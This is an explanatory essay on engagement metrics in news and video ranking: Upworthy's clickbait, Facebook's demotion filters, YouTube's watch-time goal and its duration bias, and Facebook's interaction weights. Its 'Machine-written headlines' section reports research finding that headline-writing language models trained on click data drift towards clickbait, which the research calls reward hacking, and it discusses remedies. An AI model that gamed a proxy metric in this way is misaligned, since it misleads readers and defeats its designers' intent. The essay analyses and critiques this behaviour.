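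One of those teams compared 24,333 pairs of headlines in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*. Longer headlines and those with negative emotion words again got more clicks. So did headlines with "I", "she" or "they", while those with "we" got fewer. Using "she" without a name may attract clicks partly by withholding who she is, although the comparison can't confirm that.

When Robertson and colleagues adjusted for date, they found that Upworthy's click rates fell as the site aged, and that this decline was much larger than the effect of negative words. An increase of one standard deviation in the site's age was associated with about 27% lower odds of a click, while the same-sized increase in the share of negative words was associated with 1.5% higher odds. They suggest that the site's style worked best while it was new to readers. Upworthy's audience and page layout also changed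 over that period, so novelty may not be the whole explanation. But if readers do learn to discount a style, a headline that wins a test today will be a worse choice next year, and this will happen sooner if every rival copies the style.

### Facebook's changes from 2014 to 2017

Facebook gave more prominence to posts that drew many clicks, so a teasing headline that drew clicks early reached more people and drew even more clicks. El-Arini and Tang (2014) announced the company's first countermeasure in *News Feed FYI* that August. They cited a survey in which, 80% of the time, people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article, but they did not say how many people were surveyed.

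Facebook's 2014 change used two behavioural signals. The first was how long people stayed away from Facebook after clicking a link. The company took a quick return as a sign that the article had disappointed them. The second was the ratio of clicks to likes, comments and shares, on the theory that people who valued an article would react to it afterwards. Neither signal depended on the headline's wording. YouTube had made a similar change in 2012, when it shifted from counting views towards watch time.

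Time away measures clickbait more directly than a phrase list does, because it depends on what readers do after the click. It also works in any language. But it is inaccurate for some articles. Satisfied readers come straight back when the first sentence answers the question in the headline, and disappointed readers may spend several minutes clicking through a slideshow looking for the promised picture. The second signal is also biased, because people may value an article about divorce or illness without wanting their friends to see that they liked it.

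Facebook kept adding measures of reading time. Fortune (2016) describes one added in 2015 for time spent on stories within the feed and another added in early 2016 for time spent with particular stories. In August 2016, Peysakhovich and Hendrix reported that the 2014 change had helped but that Pages, the accounts publishers and businesses run on Facebook, still relied on clickbait.

To detect clickbait from its wording, Facebook's staff sorted tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld necessary information or exaggerated the article. Software then found phrases that were common in the clickbait and rare elsewhere, much as a spam filter does. Facebook demoted links from any Page or web domain that consistently posted such headlines, and it lifted the penalty if the publisher stopped.

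This system could catch a bad headline before anyone had clicked on it. However, a phrase filter doesn't check whether the article supports a headline like "What Happens Next Is Hard To Believe", and a publisher can avoid it by rewording the teaser. The penalty also applied to publishers rather than individual posts, so a respectable newspaper could run an occasional teaser without being penalized, while a habitual offender had even its accurate headlines ranked lower. Digiday describes the main targets as content farms, sites that produce cheap articles in bulk.

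In May 2017, Facebook addressed several of these gaps with changes described in *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (Babu, Liu and Zhang, 2017). It began to judge individual posts as well as Pages and domains, so the demotion now applied to premium publishers too. It also replaced the single clickbait score with two, one for headlines that withhold information, such as "When She Looked Under Her Couch Cushions And Saw THIS", and one for headlines that exaggerate, such as one calling ginger tea the secret of everlasting youth. Babu and colleagues said that separate signals worked better for detecting both kinds. The labelled collection had grown to hundreds of thousands of headlines.

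The third change extended the filter to more languages. Phrase lists don't translate, and until then Facebook had applied its filter only to English. Peterson's *Facebook now pinpoints individual posts to keep clickbait out* lists nine languages for the first tests, including Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. Facebook added ten more during 2018, among them Hindi, Russian and Bengali. Readers in some of the world's most widely spoken languages therefore had only the behavioural signals to protect them for up to four years after the first announcement.

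The filters also covered only words. By August 2017, spammers were drawing fake play buttons on pictures, so people who clicked to watch a video were sent to a low-quality website. Others uploaded still images as videos. Fortune (2017) attributes the second trick to Facebook's ranking, which was heavily promoting video at the time and so gave spammers a reason to fake it. Facebook responded by demoting both kinds of post.

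### What happened to the publishers, and to clickbait

Upworthy began changing its editorial practices before Facebook introduced its phrase filter. Its co-founder Peter Koechley apologized in March 2015, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year". The merger followed in 2017. The timing only partly supports the idea that Facebook made Upworthy and then ruined it. The apology came seven months after Facebook's first change and 17 months before its second, and by then readers on Upworthy's own site were already clicking less. The archive's audience data include daily visitors and page views but not where the visitors came from, so they can't be used to separate the effects of Facebook's decisions from those of readers' boredom. Facebook predicted in 2014 that only "a small set of publishers" would lose traffic, and in 2016 and 2017 that most Pages would see no significant change.

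It is also uncertain whether people saw less clickbait. None of the three announcements gives clickbait's share of the feed before or after a change. To test this independently, outside raters would have to compare headlines with their articles in representative samples of what people saw at both times. The available evidence shows only that clickbait remained a problem. When Facebook withheld several quality terms from a holdout in 2019, clickbait demotion was still among those that mattered most. In 2023, according to Cunningham and colleagues, YouTube was still asking users whether their homepage had "too many 'clickbait' videos". Demotion may still have worked, because it can reduce how often people see clickbait even if publishers keep producing it.

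### Machine-written headlines

The same problem has since appeared in Google Discover, a feed of articles for smartphone users that PPC Land (2026) calls the dominant source of traffic for news publishers. On 5 February 2026, Google (2026) announced a Discover update intended to reduce "sensational content and clickbait". The company said people in its tests found the new version more useful and worthwhile, but it published neither figures nor the signals it used.

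Two weeks earlier, Google had confirmed that it would keep replacing some publishers' headlines in Discover with ones written by a language model. In one example from CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026), Google put "US reverses foreign drone ban" above a PCMag article that reported the opposite. Ars Technica had told readers not to expect Valve's Steam Machine to be priced like a games console. Google's headline, which The Decoder reproduces, was "Steam Machine price revealed". Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) points out that readers may blame the publisher for the error because Discover presents these items much like ordinary news stories.

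The Steam Machine headline creates an expectation that the article doesn't meet. To be clickbait, it would also have to raise clicks, and Google has released no click rates. The headline may be misleading simply because it was shortened. Another rewrite turned a report about one German retailer's sales into "AMD GPU tops Nvidia", which exaggerates only because it omits that the sales were from a single retailer. Journalists whose headlines Google had replaced chose many of these examples, so the examples are weak evidence of how often the system produces misleading headlines.

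Google told The Verge that the feature "performs well for user satisfaction" (Hollister, 2026, *Google won't stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*). That measure could miss the worst errors, because someone who reads a false headline saying the drone ban is over and scrolls on has no reason to feel dissatisfied.

Publishers also use language models to write headlines. Chartbeat's *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement* reports average click gains of 32% in tests that included AI-written options, compared with 6% without them. Chartbeat sells headline-testing software, and newsrooms chose when to use AI. If they also tried more options in those tests, the best one would tend to look better even if the AI wrote no better than the editors.

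Models trained on click data are already good at predicting which headline will get more clicks. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) gave models pairs of Upworthy headlines whose click rates clearly differed. A small language model, asked which headline it would click, chose the one with the higher click rate 53.7% of the time. After training on Upworthy's earlier click records, the same model was right 86.5% of the time. Opus 5.5, a leading commercial model without that training, was right 72.1% of the time, and a simple classifier that used only words and two-word phrases was right 69.4% of the time. The task was much harder when it included every headline in a test, even those with similar click rates. The trained small model then picked the best of about four headlines 46% of the time.

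Before training, the small model favoured headlines phrased as questions, although these reduced clicks. Training corrected this kind of mistake about readers' behaviour, but gave the model no information about whether readers were glad they had clicked. An Upworthy editor wrote 25 headlines and tested about five. With a model like this, a publisher could score thousands of drafts at almost no cost, and the more drafts it scores, the more likely the top one is to have scored well for reasons other than the article's merits.

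There is some direct evidence of this drift. In *Improving GenAI Content by Teaching AI the Why*, Sudhir (2026) warns that headline-writing models trained only on what won past tests often drift towards clickbait. In accompanying slides, Sudhir reports that result with Upworthy's data and calls it reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted.

*From What Works to Why It Works* tests a remedy on 23,437 headlines. A language model proposes explanations for why some headlines beat others, and the training keeps the set that most improves the results. Human judges preferred the resulting headlines 38% of the time, against 31.5% for those from ordinary training. The new headlines also contained less clickbait and hyperbole, although nothing in the method penalized either. Because the judges gave only their opinions, the test doesn't show how many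 clicks a publisher would have to give up.

A more direct approach is to penalize clickbait while the model writes. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) uses one guide to reward engaging features and another to penalize exaggeration, and an editor can adjust the weight of each. The second guide was trained on neutral headlines and exaggerated versions written by a language model. Like Facebook's phrase filter, it targets style, so it would probably let through a sober headline that gets the facts backwards, such as the one about the drone ban.

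## Time as the measure: YouTube's move from views to watch time

YouTube had trouble with clicks before Facebook began to demote clickbait. A click on a thumbnail counted as a view, and YouTube used views to decide which videos to suggest. By 2010, according to a magazine feature reposted by VideoNuze, it recommended videos that other viewers of the current video had watched. It also ranked videos with many views higher, assuming that views indicated value.

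In 2011, YouTube introduced a machine-learning system for suggestions and set it to maximize views, which rose quickly. Cristos Goodrow, who took charge of search and recommendations that year, later told Tandon, a reporter for Businessworld, that some of the sessions with more views seemed to be the worst for the viewer. In one, a viewer looking for a boxing match had to click through four videos to reach it. The misleading ones had a thumbnail of the fight but showed only somebody talking about it, and the viewer gave up on each after 30 seconds or a minute. Each misleading video still added a view, so a system trained to maximize views recommended more of them. Goodrow compared the system to a rocket booster, which takes a product far off course if its makers point it in the wrong direction.

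He gave most of these details years later, after the change he had argued for had succeeded. He did use the boxing example in a 2012 radio interview with WNYC Studios, but in a 2021 post on YouTube's blog the match was tennis at Wimbledon. The session is probably best read as an illustration, and none of the three accounts indicates how common such sessions were.

### The reply girls

In early 2012, YouTube users could post a video as a response to someone else's, and YouTube gave these responses a lot of weight when it chose what to suggest beside the original. Several women, whom other users called "reply girls", were building channels on this feature. The best known, Alejandra Gaitan, would pick a popular video, record a short and often pointless comment on it, and upload the comment under the original title with "Re:" in front. Reply girls also copied the original's tags, which made the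 two videos look closely related, and their thumbnails showed them in low-cut tops.

People clicked, found nothing they wanted and left, but YouTube had already counted a view. Many pressed "dislike" before leaving, which the system treated as engagement, so it ranked the video higher. Gaitan reportedly earned about $100 from a typical reply and close to $1,000 from some, and imitators followed.

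Suppose YouTube shows two suggestions 1,000 times each beside a popular video.

| Suggestion | Clicks | Average viewing per click | Total viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply with a suggestive thumbnail | 100 | 4 seconds | 400 seconds |
| Related clip with a plain thumbnail | 40 | 90 seconds | 3,600 seconds |

The reply gets 2.5 times as many views as the clip, but the clip gets nine times as much watch time. The thumbnail can only affect the number of clicks, and it can't keep anyone watching a video that disappoints them.

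YouTube's change to its suggestions in March 2012 hurt these channels so much that Gaitan feared it would "kill almost every reply channel". Goodrow told WNYC Studios that the change was more than a response to the reply girls, and that his team had been working on it since 2011.

### The argument for watch time

The fullest account of that work is *Stretch*, a chapter that Goodrow and Susan Wojcicki, YouTube's chief executive from 2014, contributed to John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*. Goodrow recalls that in September 2011 he emailed YouTube's leaders with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". He wanted watch time, the number of minutes people spend watching, to replace views as the company's measure of success.

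His colleagues had several reasons to object. Google's search engine was designed to send people to another site as fast as possible, so many at Google thought that trying to keep people on YouTube was backwards. Creators judged themselves by views, which would fall. Revenue would also fall, at least at first, because YouTube showed advertisements only before a video began and people would start fewer videos.

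Goodrow put the choice to the search engineers using a hypothetical search for how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it precisely in a minute, while another lasts ten minutes, is full of jokes, and may leave the viewer still unable to tie one. The engineers wanted to rank the short video first, and Goodrow wanted the long one. He reasoned that YouTube's job was to keep people engaged, and that viewers are "by definition" happier with even two minutes of a ten-minute video than with all of a one-minute video. By his account, it took him six months to win the argument.

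In March 2012, YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* compared suggesting videos by clicks to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it. YouTube said time watched would become the leading signal, though clicks would still count. It told creators that it didn't matter whether their videos lasted one minute or one hour.

A second post, which Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* dates to August, explained that YouTube now favoured videos that increased a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on whatever they watched afterwards. In October, the company extended the change from suggestions to search results. The day before, YouTube (2012) had added a report on time watched to its creator statistics, so creators could see the number that affected their ranking.

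### What happened after the switch

Views fell by about 20% in one day, according to Goodrow in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). He says he swung between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and watch time was rising. The August 2012 post had already reported an immediate increase in viewing time but didn't say how large it was. Business Insider adds that average watch time reached four minutes by May, up from one minute a year earlier, but that increase also reflects the effects of everything else YouTube changed during the year.

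The increase in watch time shows that the system had learned to find videos people watched for longer, as YouTube designed it to do, but not that viewers were better off. The steady number of visitors is more useful evidence because the new ranking did not aim at it directly, although it only rules out an early exodus. The complaints from creators are more informative. One man phoned Goodrow to say that he had quit his job to make videos and would now have to go back to work. Goodrow regarded those videos as misleading. If he was right, the switch took money away from people who had benefited under the old ranking from videos that disappointed viewers.

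The switch cost the company money only for a short time. Longer videos could include advertisements in the middle, and people who stayed longer on the site saw more advertisements overall. The company then had a financial reason to favor watch time, in addition to the user's interest.

### How watch time enters a model

A ranking model has to estimate watch time before the user plays the video. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes how YouTube made this estimate by adapting logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as whether someone will click.

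Ordinary logistic regression learns the odds of a click, meaning the number of times people clicked divided by the number of times they didn't. If YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and 50 people click, the odds are 50/950. YouTube's version gives each click a weight equal to the number of seconds the person then watched, and each impression without a click a weight of 1. A click followed by five minutes of viewing therefore counts 300 times as much as a click followed by one second. For N impressions and k clicks, with T₁ to Tₖ as the viewing times after those clicks, the model learns

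weighted odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

The expected watch time per impression is the same total divided by N. If P is the share of impressions that lead to a click, the two are related by

weighted odds = expected watch time per impression / (1 − P)

When few people click, 1 − P is close to 1, so the odds are close to the expected watch time. To rank videos for a particular person, the trained model computes a number x for each candidate and uses eˣ, the weighted odds, as the score.

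The score overstates expected watch time by about 5% at a click rate of 5% and by 43% at a click rate of 30%, so the approximation slightly favours videos with enticing thumbnails. The reply in the earlier example would still rank below the plain clip, with a score of 0.44 against 3.75.

Covington and Adams also found that deep neural networks predicted watch time better than earlier, simpler models, and that larger networks did better still. In the terms used earlier, YouTube had changed the proxy and then greatly increased the optimization strength.

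### Half of ten minutes or all of one

Ranking videos by watch time removes the advantage of a misleading thumbnail but favors longer videos. If 5% of people click on each of two videos, and they watch half of a ten-minute video on average but all of a one-minute video, the longer video gets five times as much watch time.

| Video | Viewing per click | Expected watch time per impression | Model's score |
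|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes, half watched | 300 seconds | 15 seconds | 15.8 |
| One minute, fully watched | 60 seconds | 3 seconds | 3.2 |

The longer video scores five times as high, although its viewers typically left halfway through. The shorter one can't get more than 60 seconds of watch time per click, however much people like it. Even at that maximum, people would have to click on it about four times as often for it to match the longer one's score.

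Researchers call this duration bias. Zhan (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, warns that a platform that optimizes for watch time will recommend long videos too often and overlook users' interests. *DVR* (2022), a study of short-video recommendation, found that trained models tended to amplify the differences by length already in their data.

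Ranking by the percentage of a video that people watch would put the one-minute video first, but this measure has the opposite bias from watch time, favoring short videos because they are easier to finish. Some creators had already shortened their videos in 2012 to raise that percentage, and YouTube told them in an August post that it wouldn't help. YouTube gave the same advice to creators who were padding their videos, on the grounds that longer videos are harder to sit through. Padding can still raise watch time, though. If a comedian stretches a three-minute sketch to six minutes, and the average viewer now leaves after four minutes instead of watching all three, watch time rises by a third even though the video is duller.

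It is fairer to compare watch time among videos of similar length. *DVR* proposes a measure called watch-time gain, which takes the time a viewer spent on a video, subtracts the average for videos of similar duration, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose people watch ten-minute videos for 240 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 150, and one-minute videos for 42 seconds, with a standard deviation of 15. A ten-minute video watched halfway then has a gain of (300 − 240)/150, or 0.4, while a one-minute video watched to the end has a gain of (60 − 42)/15, or 1.2, and ranks higher.

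Zhan's correction aims instead to predict watch time more accurately. It groups videos by duration, predicts where a viewing will rank within its group, and converts that rank back into seconds. This separates the effect of a video's length from that of its appeal. But because the output is still watch time, the longer of two videos that rank equally high in their groups gets the higher prediction. Zhan keeps this effect deliberately, treating it as a natural result of duration. On Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, the method increased how much video people watched. It would suit a company that wants more watch time, but one that thinks its feed contains too many long videos would need something closer to *DVR*.

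Both methods have trouble with a video that someone plays to the end. Two people who finish a 60-second video have the same recorded watch time, even if one would have watched for four more minutes and the other was about to leave. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) found that people who finish videos differ in how often they give explicit feedback, so finishing a video doesn't always mean liking it. Its model estimates how long each person would have watched if the video had been long enough. Using these estimates improved accuracy on three datasets and in a live test.

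Much of this research uses data from short-video apps, so it doesn't show how large the bias was on YouTube. YouTube's stated aim of increasing total session time might have reduced it. If viewers of the longer video leave the site after five minutes, but viewers of the one-minute video go on to watch eight minutes of something else, the short video has contributed to nine minutes of viewing. But the training method Covington and Adams describe weights a click only by the time spent on the clicked video.

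Session time can also reward a video that fails the viewer. The man who has watched ten minutes of jokes and still can't tie his bow tie may go on to another tutorial, which lengthens the session.

### A billion hours a day

In November 2012, YouTube's leaders set a goal of one billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016. Goodrow says they chose 2016 just before announcing the goal, because 2015 seemed too soon and 2017 sounded odd. That August, the company had reported more than 4 billion hours a month, or about 130 million a day. Goodrow describes the goal as a tenfold increase. To make it seem attainable, managers pointed out that it was less than 20% of the time the world spent watching television.

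The Information reported that employees were told the goal mattered more than other metrics, including revenue, and would guide every major decision. *Stretch* describes the routine that followed. Teams had their own watch-time growth targets, with separate ones for search, television screens, children's viewing and gaming. Goodrow's name appeared beside the goal at every weekly staff meeting, and he had told his manager he would resign if they missed it. Teams measured every change's effect on watch time before launching it. If a change looked likely to reduce watch time, the team had to estimate the loss and get others to agree before going ahead.

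YouTube did accept some losses in watch time. It went ahead with the demotion of "trashy" videos described earlier, although watch time was down after three weeks. But the procedure favored ideas that added watch time, since engineers could justify them by the company's main goal. They had to ask for an exception if an idea made viewing more worthwhile but shorter.

By 2016, engineers were looking for changes that might raise watch time by as little as 0.2%, and they found about 150 small gains that year. If each had added only 0.2% and the effects had fully compounded, watch time would have risen by 35%. The whole company was carrying out the hill-climbing search described earlier, and each change could be too small for anyone to ask whether viewers would have wanted it.

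The goal also didn't specify whether the added hours should come from more viewers or longer viewing. Total watch time is the number of daily viewers multiplied by the average time each spends watching, so a billion viewers watching for one hour count the same as 500 million watching for two. Wojcicki writes that when she arrived in 2014, YouTube was doing well at getting people to watch longer, which was the easier of the two. According to its research, there was more room to grow by finding new viewers than by getting teenage boys to watch twice as much. She calls the goal a "religion" within the company and says she feared it could do harm if managers handled it badly.

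YouTube reached a billion hours in October 2016. Goodrow announced the figure the following February in *You know what's cool?*, describing it as a measure of people's enjoyment. Bloomberg later reported that during those years executives were too focused on viewing time to act on staff warnings about extreme and misleading videos. According to Business Insider, the investigation drew on more than twenty current and former employees. YouTube replied that tackling harmful content remained its top priority. Former employees and executives may both remember selectively, but Wojcicki's own description of the goal makes the employees' account easier to believe.

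The goal came up again in February 2026, when Goodrow testified in a Los Angeles lawsuit over compulsive use of social media. The Straits Times' *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction* quotes him as saying that "YouTube is not designed to maximise time". That may describe YouTube's present ranking, which has used signals besides watch time for years, but it fits poorly with the four years the company spent pursuing a billion hours and with an email headed "Watch time, and only watch time".

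### Is time a fair sign of value?

YouTube's argument for watch time depends on people having other things to do. Goodrow told Tandon that people's time is precious to them, so if they spend more of it on YouTube, YouTube must be giving them more value. By this reasoning, ten minutes of watching is better evidence of value than a click, because it takes more of the viewer's time and the viewer could have left at any point.

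This is a good argument for preferring watch time to views, and the case of the reply girls supports it. It's a weaker argument for maximizing watch time, because it assumes that people stay only while they want to. Kleinberg and colleagues drop that assumption in their model of the impulsive and reflective selves. In the earlier example, sessions doubled in length while their value to the user fell to zero. Goodrow admits in his 2021 post that he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and those hours would have counted towards the billion.

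The argument also fails when people come to YouTube to get something done, because they want to spend less time there. The engineers who wanted to rank the one-minute bow-tie video first were right about any viewer in a hurry. Goodrow answered that such a viewer would choose the short video anyway. That works if the short video is near the top of the page, but its ranking was the point in dispute. The boxing fan's search shows the same problem. Four misleading videos watched for 30 to 60 seconds each would have added two to four minutes of watch time, which is much less than a good video would add but would still count as a gain.

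Watch time includes hours when viewers pay little or no attention. A playlist may run while someone cooks, and videos may keep playing after the viewer has fallen asleep or left the room. This matters more as viewing moves to television sets, on which people in the United States watch 200 million hours of YouTube a day, according to Alphabet in May 2026. Background play can have value, as when someone enjoys three hours of quiet music while working, but watch time counts it the same as three hours of a lecture followed closely.

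In the WNYC interview, Goodrow compared ranking by clicks to a shop assistant who recommends the camera that most people buy. Ranking by watch time, he said, was like having customers tell the shop how much they liked the camera after buying it. That comparison describes a survey, whereas watch time is closer to recording how many hours each customer spent using the camera, including the hours spent struggling to work it. YouTube began asking viewers directly in 2015. Wojcicki acknowledges in *Stretch* that two ten-minute videos have the same watch time, but one may make the viewer happier.

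## Interactions as the measure: Facebook's 2018 change

Nearly six years after YouTube adopted watch time, Facebook concluded that it was giving time too much weight. Video from publishers and businesses had spread through its News Feed, and people tended to watch it without doing anything else. On 11 January 2018, the company announced that it would favour posts that prompted friends and relatives to interact. Its new measure, which it called meaningful social interactions (MSI), was a weighted count of likes, reactions, comments and shares.

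### Two reasons for the change

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave users' well-being as the reason for the change. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming media was less good for people than interacting with others. He also presented the change as a sacrifice, since he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change, according to internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz describe in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users would eventually stop using Facebook. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the company's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they had concluded that professionally made video was probably part of the problem.

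These reasons are compatible. If video was crowding out posts from friends, showing more of those posts could help both users and the company. An employee in a training video argued that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But the two aims need different measures of success, because a bitter argument with 200 comments helps reverse a decline in comments even if it harms the people arguing.

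### How Facebook set the weights

Staff had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw resharing as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

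Staff also looked at experiments that had given some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write. The weights therefore reflected partly what users valued and partly what would get them to post more, which was the company's aim. Jenna Burrell of the research nonprofit Data & Society told Metz that the work seemed limited, because the internal note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

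For the first half of 2018, Facebook used this scale:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A photo or video also qualified a message or a reshare. Hagey and Horwitz give different values for event replies but agree on the rest. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number for the closeness of the people involved, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers:

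MSI = closeness × (likes + 5 × reactions + 5 × plain reshares + 15 × event replies + 30 × significant comments, messages and reshares)

Ranking uses predicted interactions instead of counted ones. The invented posts below, which each reach 1,000 people, show what the weights favour. Friends respond to the family photo, with an assumed multiplier of 1, and strangers respond to the political quarrel.

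| | Family photo | Political quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 120 | 30 |
| Emoji reactions | 30 "love" | 40 "angry" |
| Significant comments | 6 | 50 |
| Plain reshares | 0 | 10 |
| Points before closeness | 450 | 1,780 |
| Closeness | 1 | 0.3 |
| MSI | 450 | 534 |

The photo gets more responses than the quarrel, 156 against 130, but the quarrel scores higher. Comments supply 84% of the quarrel's points, enough to outweigh the penalty for strangers. If the people arguing belonged to the same group, the quarrel would score 890, and if they were friends, 1,780. An insult earns as many points as a condolence if each has five different words.

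### Early results

In tests run in August 2018, MSI slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. A research note from November 2019 described it as "beneficial for most metrics", including revenue. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz lists time spent looking at News Feeds among the increases. The two accounts may refer to different parts of the service.

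The benefits were uneven and didn't last. By April 2018, Facebook had found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it was using a mixture of MSI and video in 11 countries. In early 2019, about a year after the change, the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer helped to increase sessions, which meant it no longer served the company's own goal of retaining users.

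Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt their feeds had got worse. They did find posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, but according to Hagey and Horwitz, the harm from the weight on comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

Company researchers found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares". This is a correlation, and it may have been true before 2018, since people have always passed on shocking stories. But a formula that rewards reshares will disproportionately reward such material.

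### The complaints from BuzzFeed and political parties

In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive content was going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while the company's pieces on animals and self-care struggled. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

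BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, because its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's staff took the complaint seriously enough to check it. In November, a researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and that the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and sites. This was also a correlation, and a provocative article may attract both hostile comments and clicks without one causing the other. Either way, a publisher who noticed the pattern had a reason to provoke people.

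European politicians told Facebook that they had responded to this incentive. After a trip to the European Union, two of the company's researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. The team attributed the shift to the 2018 change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement and that "you use what works". Facebook heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

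These accounts offer direct evidence of how party staff understood the ranking, but politicians also have reason to blame someone else for their own attacks. A Washington Post investigation republished by Stars and Stripes (2021) compared the Polish complaints with public data. Sotrender, a Polish analytics firm, found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. Yet Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing Law and Justice party's main page became more positive after 2018. Sotrender examined only official pages, and much of the parties' fighting took place elsewhere, so the data neither confirm nor rule out the unnamed party's account.

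Evidence from the United States does not establish the cause any more firmly. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) cites figures from NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media, showing that engagement in early 2019 was 50% above its 2018 level and that "angry" was the top reaction to political content. Nieman Lab cautions that the same stories might have risen without the new ranking. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* covers research by Kevin Reuning and his co-authors, who suggest that the change may have doubled the shares of local Republican parties' posts relative to those of local Democratic parties. The timing fits, but Reuning acknowledged that nobody could establish the cause without access to the algorithm.

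### Downstream MSI

Facebook's value function also included a term called downstream MSI, which predicted how much people other than the viewer would comment on and reshare a post as it passed along a chain of reshares. A post could therefore rise in someone's feed because strangers several steps away were likely to respond to it.

Suppose a user has a 1% chance of resharing a post, and a reshare typically leads to 2,000 points' worth of comments and further reshares. At full weight, the downstream term would add 20 points to the post's score for that user, compared with one point for a guaranteed like.

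Facebook's data scientists tested lowering this term for civic and health posts and found that it reduced the spread of false content. This test is stronger evidence than the correlations, although Hagey and Horwitz don't give the size of the effect. Facebook made the change for both categories in the spring of 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the removal to other kinds of content. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues about Zuckerberg's response, writing, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad." She said he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

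In Stepanov's paraphrase, Zuckerberg set a condition but did not refuse outright. The condition was hard to meet because Zuckerberg was judging the change by MSI, the measure whose faults the change was meant to correct. Downstream MSI promoted posts that would collect comments and reshares, so removing it would be expected to reduce MSI unless people replaced those interactions with others.

Facebook made exceptions in countries where it feared violence. Changes were already under way in Ethiopia and Myanmar when Stepanov briefed Zuckerberg. In *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal post that gives no year, Facebook staff announced a one-month test in most of the countries they considered most at risk, excluding the United States. They divided 3% of users among three treatments and kept 1% as a control group. One treatment removed downstream MSI for all content, another slowed posts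 that were spreading quickly through reshares, and the third demoted posts at least two reshares away from the original.

Staff wanted the fix to cover all content because the software that identified civic posts missed many of them in these countries. The existing fix worked only on posts the software recognized, so it was least reliable in some of the places where false rumours were most dangerous.

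### The angry reaction

Facebook had added five emoji reactions beside the like: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017 its ranking counted each as five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji took more effort and showed a stronger response. The company told the news site Mashable only that reactions counted "a little more than likes". A screenshot in Nieman Lab (2021) shows an employee asking whether the plan would give the feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content".

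The documents behind Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, show how the weights then changed:

| Date | "Angry" | "Love" |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Washington Post's headline singled out anger when Facebook had raised the weight of all five emojis. The objection is fair regarding Facebook's motive, but treating the emojis alike was the mistake, because people use "angry" to show disapproval. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click it on things they disliked, and the ranking would then have shown them more of those things.

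In 2019, the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on political misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. Staff proposed lower weights for the riskier emojis that year, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute. One employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out", meaning caution about favouring some emotions over others. Later research found that users consistently disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts. Public relations also influenced the final decision. According to a proposal dated 31 July 2020, staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend.

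After the weight went to zero, company data scientists found that users got less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook was unaffected. Merrill and Oremus don't report how large the improvements were or how the data scientists measured them. In the same round of changes, Facebook stopped counting single-character comments; a comment consisting of a full stop had previously been worth 15 likes.

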